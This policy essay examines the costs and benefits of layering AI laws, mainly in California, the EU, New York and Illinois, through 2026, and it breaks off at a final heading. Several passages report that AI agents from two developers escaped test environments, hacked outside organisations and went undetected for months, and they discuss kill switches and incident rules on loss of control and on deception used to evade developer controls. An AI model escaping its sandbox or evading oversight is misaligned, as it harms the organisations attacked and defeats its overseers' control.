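# The costs and benefits of passing new AI laws before earlier ones are implemented

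## How an AI law takes effect, and what can happen when another follows early

An AI law is a statute that puts duties on people who build, sell or use artificial intelligence. It may require a company to test a system before release, or an employer to tell applicants that software ranked them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27 state laws passed from 2023 to 2025 that affect private companies, spread across 14 states, along with one federal law. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts all AI laws, whoever they bind, and reports that 46 states enacted at least one in 2025 and 29 did so in the first half of 2026. The European Union has one broad statute for all its member countries, the AI Act.

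Implementation, the work of making a signed law function, can take years. It includes regulations, standards, guidance, staffing, company preparation and enforcement. Legislatures often pass another law on the same matter before agencies have issued the first law's regulations or enforced it for the first time, a practice called layering. People disagree about whether layering makes anyone safer or mainly produces churn, meaning changes to legal duties that make firms or agencies redo work without adding protection.

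### From signature to working law

A statute's effective date is the day it comes into force. The application date, which California lawyers call the operative date, is the day a particular duty in the statute starts to bind the firms it covers. The two dates often fall on the same day. When they differ, the statute is law on its effective date only in the sense that changing it takes another act of the legislature, a California appeal court held in *People v. Camba* (1996), one of the rulings in Capitol Weekly's *California courts and effective versus operative dates*. People's rights stay much as they were until the application date.

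Under Casemine's *Cal. Gov. Code § 9600*, a California statute takes effect by default on the January 1 that follows a 90-day period after enactment. Urgency statutes take effect immediately, but the legislature can set a later date for applying them. It did so in 1983 with a fine for convicted felons, which became law in September but did not apply until January. The appeal judges who considered the fine said they did not know why the legislature would rush a law into force and then postpone its application.

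Usually the gap has a clearer purpose: it gives people time to write the details that the statute leaves out. An agency may write regulations, which are binding and more detailed than the statute. Engineers on standards bodies may write technical standards. If a statute requires a system to be accurate, for example, a standard sets out how to measure accuracy and how much is enough. In the EU, a company that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. Until the standard exists, each company has to work out for itself what would satisfy the duty.

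A law also needs a named enforcer, such as an agency or an attorney general, with staff and legal powers. The first investigation or fine then shows companies how the enforcer interprets the law. Some laws skip steps. California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, was signed in September 2024 and began to apply in January 2026 with little guidance beyond its own wording. The law firm Cooley found in *State AI Laws* (2026) that by April no clear pattern had emerged for what the summary should look like.

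The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions took effect in stages. Its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models (the large models behind chatbots and many other products) from August 2025. For the next year, the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises those makers, could deal with them only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, examine models and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In October the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments that summer and hacked other organisations. By early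 December, 28 months after the Act entered into force, it was still assessing their replies and preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### Three ways to change a law before it applies

The mildest change a later law can make is to postpone an earlier law's application date without changing its duties. In July 2026 the EU did this for the AI Act's high-risk systems, which are AI used in listed sensitive areas or built into regulated products. The duties for the sensitive areas were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for the products a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators hurried the change through, and it took effect six days before the August 2026 deadline, according to the dates in White & Case's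 *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

A legislature can also amend a law's duties or add new ones. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on the most capable AI models, in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite parts of it. The March 2026 amendments removed a prohibition on models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and shifted the law towards reporting and transparency.

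Finally, a legislature can repeal a statute and replace it with a different one on the same matter. California did this in September 2026 with its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a law on children's data. The replacement, AB 226, is similar but stricter, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A replacement can also be much lighter, like the one a Colorado working group drafted for that state's AI Act.

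One bill can do several of these things. According to National Law Review's *California's Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026), California's AB 853 delayed a 2024 law on labelling AI-generated content by seven months and extended it to new kinds of company, with start dates as late as 2028. The EU's 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk duties and created new bans. Calling either one "a delay" would mislead a company facing a new duty, so it makes sense to classify changes duty by duty.

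### What layering may cost

The most obvious cost is repeated work. Companies often make a compliance investment, meaning the money and staff time they spend to meet a duty, well before the duty applies. California's labelling law, for example, requires a free detection tool, hidden labels inside images and audio, and licence contracts that pass the labelling duty on to customers. If the legislature only delays such a law, the work is still useful and the company has just done it early. If the legislature changes a definition, engineers and lawyers may have to revise part of the work. If it repeals and replaces the law, some of the work may become useless, which makes it a stranded compliance cost.

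Firms that have done less to comply have less to lose this way, and some have done little. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed people working on AI projects, who reported little effort so far on mapping the AI Act's requirements and checking that they met them. Several organisations had policies only in draft. Respondents expected the work to grow substantially once the Act applied in full, and some feared expensive rework if they found problems late, so late preparation can also be expensive even if the law does not change.

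Firms may also put off decisions because they expect the rules to change. Economists call the benefit of postponing an irreversible decision the value of waiting, and researchers have estimated it for US coal plants. The evidence is weaker for AI. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) cites a growing body of studies and surveys that associate legal uncertainty around AI rules with hesitant investment and uneven readiness. However, much of that uncertainty comes from the difficulty of turning abstract legal language into tests. A law can be vague even if it is never amended, and an amendment that clarifies it might end the hesitation.

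Agencies also have to redo work. When legislators add tasks without adding staff, they create what political scientists call bureaucratic overload, a concept set out in *Bureaucratic Overload and Organizational Policy Triage*. Officials then ration their effort, and some duties get little of it. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on this rationing, argue that policies have piled up for decades without matching growth in administrative capacity. Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach (2025), in *Administrative overload and policy triage*, argue that adding a policy without adding capacity can make policy as a whole less effective. A legislature can avoid this by paying for new staff along with the new law, and Knill and colleagues find that some agencies have kept up.

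An example from outside AI is a 2025 California bill that would have required the state's film commission to collect new data on its tax credit programme. The latest version of the programme had started that July, and the commission would have had to overhaul the data collection it had just refined for the launch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October. His message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), asked for more time for the recent reforms to work.

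Legislators who act early also do without evidence from the first law. Cooley reported that, as of April 2026, many of the 18 AI laws California enacted in 2023 and 2024 had seen no enforcement and no further guidance. Legislators writing a second law at that point have to guess what the first will achieve. Newsom made this argument when he vetoed a bill on automated decision technology at work (software that makes, or strongly shapes, decisions about people). He wrote that forthcoming regulations from the state's privacy agency would cover part of the problem, and that "we should assess the efficacy of these regulations" before legislating again. Evidence is also harder to get later, because once two laws bind the same firms at about the same time, it is difficult to tell which of them changed anything.

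Postponing a deadline can also make companies less likely to believe the next one. A company that had a system in one of the AI Act's sensitive areas ready for August 2026 spent the money sixteen months before it had to, while a rival that did nothing avoided that early expense. Both now have reason to doubt the next deadline. EU legislators seem to have seen this risk, since they called on the Commission in the 2026 regulation to have supporting measures ready in time "to avoid further delays". Nobody can observe this effect directly before the next deadline, and even then a firm that misses it may have other reasons.

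### What an early second law may gain

Some gaps in a law are visible as soon as it is written, before any enforcement. California's 2024 labelling law applied to the makers of AI image, video and audio tools. A hidden label in a picture does little good if the site showing the picture never reads it, and in 2025 the legislature extended the law to large online platforms. Other apparent gaps turn out to be covered by older law. Newsom called a bill on social media algorithms "premature" because the state had not yet worked out whether its existing civil rights laws covered them.

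Correcting a mistake in a law costs least before the duty applies, when few firms have built anything around it. The AI Act's definition of a "safety component", which helps to decide whether a product's AI counts as high-risk, was so unclear that it could have covered systems that posed no such risk. The 2026 regulation clarified that a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, so features that serve only convenience or efficiency have no safety function. A component whose failure would endanger people or property still falls under the definition. If legislators had waited for the first disputes, companies would have spent money on unnecessary certification. Utah corrected its AI law after it took effect. The law came into force seven weeks after it was signed in 2024, and the legislature narrowed its disclosure rules in 2025, after legislators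 and companies had raised concerns about how they worked. By then Utah had some experience with the law, though little of it came from enforcement, which was still limited in 2026.

Sometimes new harms emerge before a law takes effect. After the EU adopted the AI Act, "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, spread widely. The 2026 regulation added a ban on these apps and on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Legislators would have learned little about these apps from evidence on how well the Act's older bans worked, because none of those bans named this harm. The same reasoning applies to new capabilities, such as agents that break out of their test environments. However, this argument is easy to overuse, because almost any new AI product can look like a new danger to somebody.

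### Two claims and five questions

Those who want legislatures to wait argue that a first law should be in effect long enough to produce evidence before anyone writes a second. They say that passing a second law sooner makes firms and agencies redo work without making people safer.

Those who want legislatures to act argue that AI products and their harms change faster than regulations, standards and enforcement can. They say that delaying a needed law until an earlier one is implemented leaves people exposed to those harms.

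The same five questions, put to every case from California to New York City, give these claims something to answer to:

1. How long did each law have before the next one?
2. Did the later law delay, narrow or extend the earlier one?
3. What did firms and agencies have to redo?
4. What evidence from the first law was available?
5. Is there any sign of a change in safety?

The interval between one law and the next depends on the date from which it is measured. New York amended its RAISE Act about three months after it was signed. Measuring from the date the first law starts to apply is often more informative, and the interval can then be negative, because the second law may come before the first one binds anyone.

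For the third question, a trade group's estimate from before a vote is weaker evidence than a record of what firms spent, and plans that a company never carried out cost it little. Evidence from the first law can include fines, court rulings, incident reports, company disclosures or an agency's own review. Legislators may ignore such evidence, so it matters whether they used it.

Safety is the hardest to judge because some harms are rare and others stay hidden from the people who suffer them. Job applicants whom software screened out, for example, seldom learn why. Compliance is a poor measure of safety, since a company can publish every document a statute requires without changing its product. Where nobody has counted the harms, the next best evidence is a change in the product, such as a chatbot responding differently to a child's message about suicide after the law takes effect.

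## California's laws on the most advanced AI models, 2024 to 2026

California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, by the state's count, so its laws reach many frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In the two years to September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one bill on these developers and signed a less strict one. He then signed two laws on auditors who might check the developers' work, and nine days later he told state agencies to consider reviving parts of the vetoed bill.

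### From the veto to SB 53

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely (a "kill switch") and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in a risky setting. He thought that smaller models could be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

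Newsom also convened a group of researchers to advise on a better approach, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state Supreme Court justice, summed up its principles as transparency and "trust but verify".

SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, wrote transparency requirements into law and took effect on 1 January 2026. It provides for published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and civil penalties, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish, and follow, a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to build a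 biological weapon. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing that July, reports that an earlier draft of SB 53 required independent audits. Large developers would have hired an auditor every year to check whether they were following their own protocols. The auditor would have had access to any material reasonably needed for the check, and the results would have gone to the attorney general. Legislators cut this requirement before passing the bill. They cut similar clauses from other AI bills, including one on companion chatbots, and by July 2026 no bill with an independent audit requirement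 for AI had become law in California.

The committee took its explanation from a letter in which four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed an auditing bill. The groups said that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a field, with no full set of standard procedures, no robust rules of conduct and too few resources for such complex work. The committee concluded that legislators wanted audits and that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may carry them out and to what standard.

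### SB 53's first year

Anthropic published the framework required by SB 53 in December 2025, before the law took effect. Anthropic and other leading developers had already been publishing similar documents voluntarily, so the main change for them was that violating their own frameworks became illegal.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, publicly accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework promised for models with its level of hacking ability. OpenAI said it had complied. The dispute was over how to read an ambiguous passage in the framework and how autonomous the model was, and outsiders could not settle either point from the published documents. An auditor with the access that the earlier draft provided could at least have told the attorney general what the company had tested.

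That summer's hacks by escaped AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic were a harder test. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the hacks had captivated the public. Newsom wrote in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) that some had gone undetected for months.

An incident-reporting duty ought to cover events like these, but SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. So if an agent breaks into another company's servers but injures nobody, its developer may have no clear duty to tell the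 state.

It is not public whether the companies reported these hacks to California anyway. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Newsom's September order gives a long list of reasons for acting, but the list includes no fine, lawsuit or official finding under SB 53.

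SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law every year in light of new technology, international standards and comments from interested groups. Its first recommendations are also due by 1 January 2027. Newsom did not wait for them, and in September he asked a different agency for broader proposals by mid-November. An earlier proposed ballot measure would have created a new state commission to regulate frontier AI companies. The Legislative Analyst's Office published its review of the measure, *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), 19 days after SB 53 took effect.

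When legislators passed the next two laws in August 2026, the only public evidence from SB 53 was the published frameworks and a disputed accusation. It is hard to say whether the law had made anyone safer. The agents escaped while it was in force, so publishing frameworks was not enough to prevent that. But nobody can count any incidents the frameworks did prevent, and a law based on disclosure was always likely to work slowly.

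### Rules for auditors, and no duty to hire one

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both deal with auditors and ask nothing of developers.

The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide who can become an "independent verification organization", an auditor that the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must write application requirements, criteria for approval, and procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that proves incompetent, careless with security or too close to the companies it assesses. An approved organisation may charge a company a normal market fee, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Starting a year after its approval, it must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding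 or governance that affect its independence.

The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature.

Developers do not have to hire a verifier or follow the standards to build and sell AI in California, and missing a standard does not by itself make them liable. The only legal consequence is in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

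AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. A 2025 draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it and required them to keep their records for ten years. The Government Operations Agency estimated that version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

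Earlier versions of SB 813 were much stronger. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes each version. In the first, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Later versions replaced this with a state commission on AI standards. On 24 August 2026 legislators removed the commission and the two tiers of safety standards it would have written. An earlier version had passed the Senate by 31 votes to 7, and the final one passed there by 37 to 0.

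The two laws build on SB 53 rather than duplicate it, because they put no new work on the developers it covers. Under SB 53, a company publishes a document that an outsider could check, and SB 813 gives the state a way to decide whose checks to trust. Jerry McNerney, the senator behind SB 813, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that it carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel, the same panel whose report led to SB 53. However, nothing yet obliges a developer to give a verifier access.

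TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that California could later have two parallel auditing systems, because legislators were negotiating separate audit rules for chatbots at the same time. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by directing the agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable.

McNerney's claim that SB 813 was the first law of its kind in the country is doubtful. According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026), Virginia's governor had approved in April a bill on the same kind of organisation.

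### Too early or too late

Business groups called both auditing bills premature. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies said that AB 1405 would impose mandatory audits before there were standards or qualified auditors. This overstated the bill, which only set rules for audits that another statute might require, and California had no such statute. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group for software companies, objected that SB 813 would have the state choose who performs outside audits before deciding which uses of AI need them.

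Each objection is reasonable alone, but if the state accepted both, it could not require audits until auditors exist and could not recognise auditors until it requires audits. Different groups raised the two objections, so neither contradicted itself. Setting up the auditors first seems cheaper, because the state can revise bad criteria before any company has to rely on them, whereas a bad audit mandate would cost developers money from its first day.

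The alliance's more specific worries are stronger. SB 813 does not require verifiers to have minimum experience or recognised accreditation, yet state approval will make them look credible to customers and judges. Because an audit counts as evidence in court, companies may feel they have to buy one for protection, which would make the voluntary system compulsory in practice. The alliance also feared that early criteria would favour particular testing methods before the field had worked out which are good. OpenAI, one of its members, was more positive about California's laws, calling them a step in the right direction, though it said it would prefer a federal requirement.

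Supporters of moving faster pointed first to the summer's incidents. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports dozens of cases in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Supporters also cited the general speed of AI progress. That argument was made in June 2026 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that SB 53 covers.

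Amodei wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". He argued that risks which had been abstract a few years earlier had arrived, and compared advanced models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He proposed that a qualified third party should test models above a threshold of computing power for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

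Anthropic had been more cautious in March 2024, when it wrote that some form of outside testing would probably become a legal requirement but that it was not obvious what kind would work. It said the way to find out was to build prototypes and gather evidence. Amodei has a commercial interest in requiring outside testing, since large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. But Anthropic would have to be tested too, and the computing threshold would exempt most small developers.

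One argument for passing new AI laws without waiting for evidence from earlier ones is that AI changes quickly. If capabilities change a great deal within a year, then by the time a state has drafted and applied a law and reviewed the reports it collected, the evidence describes systems that few people still use. On this view, a state that waits for the evidence will always be regulating the previous generation of systems, and waiting becomes riskier as systems become more capable because mistakes do more harm.

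SB 53's definition of an incident supports this. Legislators wrote it in 2025, and within nine months of its taking effect, AI agents were doing things that a regulator would want to know about but that a company might not have to report. News coverage was enough to reveal this gap without an enforcement record.

The argument is weaker as a case for mandatory audits. Faster AI progress does not produce more qualified auditors, and it makes detailed technical rules go out of date sooner. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, wanted to address the second problem by keeping technical requirements out of the statute and letting a permanent expert commission update them. Legislators removed that commission in August, leaving an instruction to the agency to review its criteria regularly. Widening the definition of an incident takes a few lines of statute and could work immediately,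 but an audit mandate passed today could not work until there were enough qualified auditors.

### The September order and the next round of bills

Part of Newsom's order of 18 September sped up implementation of the laws he had just signed. The Government Operations Agency must now write its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires, and complete its first tasks under AB 1405 by 1 December 2027.

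The rest of the order looked towards new legislation. Newsom asked the agency to report on four possible changes:

- placing verifiers inside the labs of large frontier developers for regular audits
- having verifiers check the frameworks and risk reports that developers file
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, which verifiers would test
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include loss of control

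Kuang pointed out that some of these had been in SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. If he had signed it, its shutdown and audit duties would have applied before the agents escaped, but they would not necessarily have stopped the agents. A kill switch helps only if somebody notices that something is wrong, and some of these agents worked unnoticed for months. Outside auditors might have had a better chance of spotting the problem, although they could easily have missed it if they visited only once a year.

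The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November and went further than the order. The state would set minimum safety standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. It could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors. The report advised against imposing that cap immediately. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, urges legislators to impose it now because it may be too late by the time the danger is clear.

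These proposals would change the core of SB 53. Companies now write their own frameworks, and they would have to revise them to meet the state's minimum, though much of their risk assessment work would carry over. The proposals would also make SB 813's voluntary system compulsory, perhaps before the state has approved any verifiers. SB 813 takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, had expected something like this. She told MLex (2026) that the September laws were infrastructure for later audit requirements, and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

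On 1 December, Newsom said that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could start administrative work on AI bills that he expected to pass within months (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Four legislators had drafted bills based on the November recommendations. Newsom hoped for a special session, which would let the laws take effect immediately, but the decision will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on".

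Starting early could save months, but the bill may still change, as SB 813 did. As late as July 2026, it assigned the work to the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which was to set up a commission. Any officials there who had begun preparing would have had to stop, because the final law assigned the work to a different agency and the commission was never created.

The agency that got the work already had to give the legislature a plan by 1 January 2027 for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 53 provides for. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, the page that tracks this plan, listed no filing as of August 2026. The November recommendations, the verifier criteria and the auditor registry added to this work, and SB 813 included no funding. The overload that political scientists describe tends to begin this way, though the agency published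 its November recommendations on time or within two days of the deadline.

### New York and Illinois

The duties in New York's RAISE Act start on 1 January 2027, so the March 2026 rewrite came before the original version applied to anyone. The rewrite brought the law close to SB 53, with the same group of large developers publishing frameworks. Companies probably lost little by the change, because Governor Kathy Hochul had agreed the amendments in advance and they had no good reason to prepare for the original text.

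In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which largely copies SB 53 but would also require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a duty that California had cut. The auditor would report on whether the company had substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. State officials could read the full report, and the company would publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and by the start of July Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he intended to sign it.

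Copying SB 53 probably lowered the cost of the later laws in New York and Illinois. A developer that has written a framework for California can reuse most of it in those states, and legislators there started from a text that companies had already accepted. This judgement is based on the wording of the laws, not on records of what companies spent.

These savings end where the other states' laws differ from California's. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California normally requires them within 15 days, so a company needs either two procedures or one that meets the shorter deadline. The Illinois audit is an entirely new cost, and it depends on "generally accepted auditing standards", which business groups in California say do not yet exist for AI. If the Government Operations Agency meets its May 2027 deadline, its criteria for verifiers could help fill that gap, and Illinois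 might then get more immediate use out of SB 813 than California does.

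## California's rules for labelling AI-generated content

Each new California law on frontier developers has so far left the earlier ones largely unchanged, but legislators have repeatedly rewritten SB 942, which covers AI-generated pictures, video and sound. They passed it in 2024, postponed and expanded it in 2025, and changed all of its main duties in September 2026, eight weeks after those duties took effect.

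### What the 2024 law required

SB 942 took effect on 1 January 2025, and its duties were due to apply a year later, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). It covered companies that made generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, if those systems were open to the public in California. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes these companies' duties.

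A provider had to put a hidden mark in every picture, video or audio file its system made. The mark had to record the provider's name, the system and its version, the date, and an identifier unique to the file. The provider also had to let users add a visible label, and to run a free detection tool where anyone could upload a file or paste a link to check whether the provider's system had made it. The law did not require marks on AI-written text.

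Providers that licensed their systems to other companies had to require by contract that the licensee keep the marking working, and had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled it. State, city and county lawyers could sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation.

Engineers can hide a mark in content using metadata or a watermark. Metadata is a record attached to a file, like the time and location a phone stores with a photo. A watermark is a pattern in the image or sound itself, too faint for people to notice. Each provider's detection tool only had to recognise that provider's output, so somebody with a suspicious video might have to try several tools. A common format would avoid this, and an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has been developing one.

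### Why the law had to reach platforms

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) noted that screenshots, file compression and programs like Photoshop can all strip a hidden watermark. People can also pass off a real photo as AI-made by feeding it into an AI system that returns it unchanged except for an added watermark.

Many people see AI images on social media, where a provider's mark doesn't help them if the platform removes it when processing an upload or never shows it. SB 942 put no duty on platforms.

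AB 853, signed on 13 October 2025, dealt with both problems. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires social networks, search engines, and file-sharing and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users to look for marks that follow widely adopted standards and show users what they find. These platforms may not knowingly remove the marks. From the same date, sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to mark its output. From 2028, makers of phones, cameras and voice recorders must set new devices to mark recordings by default. The committee described the result as a three-step plan to label AI content as fake, label much real content as real, and show the labels online.

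Extending the law to platforms may matter more than anything in the original version. KQED's *California Leads US With New AI Transparency Law* quotes Stephen Sharp Queener, a researcher at Starling Lab, who wrote that the platform duties, if enforced, "will no doubt have a larger effect on our information economy".

Industry groups asked legislators to vote against the bill. TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2025), sent on behalf of a coalition, welcomed the later start dates but objected that SB 942 had not yet taken effect, that C2PA and others were still developing standards, and that the bill introduced new ideas too late for discussion. The objection about standards proved partly justified. Legislators rewrote the platform duties in AB 2713, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, three months before the duties apply.

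The AB 2713 text published by CalMatters (2026) widens the search for marks to those "associated with" a file as well as those inside it, and extends the ban on stripping marks to files that users download from the platform. Platforms could previously let users inspect a mark by downloading the file with the mark attached. The new text replaces this option with offering the marking data alone, in a form that is hard to attach to something else, which should make it harder to put a genuine record on a fake. A platform that built its system to the 2025 text would have to check each of these points, though most of the work should carry over.

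### What a prepared provider could keep

A provider that was ready for 1 January 2026 could keep all its compliance work when AB 853 was signed in October 2025, because the bill did not change the sections on marks, labels, tools or licences. Its only loss was spending the money seven months early. If it also ran a large platform, as Google and Meta do, it had to plan new work for 2027.

Newsom signed the latest amendment, SB 1000, on 30 September 2026 as chapter 861 of that year's statutes. It applied at once because legislators had passed it as an urgency measure. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) compares the old and new duties, and the table below sorts them by what a provider that had prepared for the old ones could reuse.

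| Work done for SB 942 | What the provider can keep | What it has to change or can drop |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Provider's name, system and version, date and time, identifier | Add whether the system created or altered the file; make the mark comply or work with recognised industry standards |
| Visible label option | Nothing it still needs by law | Can drop it |
| Detection tool | Free access, uploads and links, display of origin data, user feedback | Follow stricter limits on personal information; ignore minor edits such as cropping; can send users to another company's tool instead |
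| Licence terms | The duty to act on a breach it knows about | Tell licensees their obligations; within 72 hours of discovering a breach, end the licence or send a notice; report licensees that do not respond properly to the attorney general |

For a provider already using a common format, the change to the mark is probably small. A provider that invented its own format might have to rebuild much of its system, but there should be few of these because SB 942 already required marks "consistent with widely accepted industry standards". The visible label is the clearest stranded compliance cost, but adding a caption to a picture is cheap. Some providers may also regret having built a detection tool that they could now borrow. Only the companies know what these changes cost them, since the statutes show only which tasks changed.

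The timing of SB 1000 did more damage than its content. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote both SB 942 and SB 1000, intended the changes to take effect before SB 942's duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. SB 1000 passed the Senate in May by 33 votes to 1 and was ready for a final Assembly vote at the start of July, but the Assembly amended it on 21 August and passed it four days later (CalMatters, 2026). As a result, the original version of SB 942 was binding for 59 days while SB 1000 was pending.

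A provider that had not built the visible label option by August could build it for a duty that was about to end, or break the law and wait. If courts counted one violation a day, a provider that waited risked $295,000 in penalties. SB 1000 then ended any lawsuit filed over conduct that the new text allows, so that provider would probably have paid no penalty. On 3 August, Morgan Lewis had advised companies to check the pending bills before implementing or updating their compliance programmes. This sensible advice shows how a pending amendment can weaken a law that is already binding.

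Companies that had good reason not to prepare were affected more. SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold, so small providers became subject to the law on the day Newsom signed the bill, though they had had months to notice that change. SB 942 had also exempted services that offer only their own television, streaming, films or interactive experiences. In June the committee reported that Becker, after talks with industry, had agreed to keep that exemption unchanged. The August amendments limited it to video games, giving the other services 40 days' notice.

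Becker defended removing the threshold by arguing that marking costs little compared with developing a model. This is true for a company that trains its own model but less convincing for a small firm that adapts someone else's, though both can lower the cost by using another company's tool.

### Were the changes worth making?

Becker gave several reasons for SB 1000. One was that the leading marking technologies had changed since 2024, so the law no longer described them accurately. Another was that platforms would only have to read marks that follow widely adopted specifications, while providers could use other formats. This overstated the gap, since SB 942 did mention industry standards. But the test for platforms was stricter, so a mark that met the requirement for providers might still have failed it.

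Becker said the law took so long to start because legislators wanted to be sure its technical standards were practical, according to *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026). The technology kept changing in the meantime, so the delay helped make another amendment necessary.

Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, raised another problem. People with conditions such as ALS sometimes speak through AI-generated voices, and a compulsory mark could present their own words as synthetic and reveal that they have a disability. SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029, after which their marks must identify them as assistive technology. A provider that falsely claims the exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation, counted daily. If legislators had waited for enforcement to reveal this problem,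 disabled people would have been harmed first.

The case for dropping the visible label is weaker. Becker argued that visible labels lead people to assume that anything unlabelled is authentic. However, the notices that platforms must show from 2027 could have the same effect, at least until many cameras mark real pictures. The firm ForensicVB wrote that abusers reportedly label real images of child abuse as AI-generated so that investigators will look elsewhere. But abusers can add such a label with any photo editor, whether or not AI providers offer one. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which had sponsored AB 853, objected that visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to recognise AI content.

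Legislators wrote the deletion into the bill before the duty had applied to anyone. A few months of use under the first law would have helped, because it might have shown whether people chose to add the labels and how viewers understood them.

TechNet's position also changed. In 2025 it complained about legislating before SB 942 took effect. In June 2026, while still asking for further amendments, it called SB 1000's updates "vital" because they were needed before the August start. Companies evidently object less to an early second law when it removes a duty they dislike.

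### A start date shared with the EU

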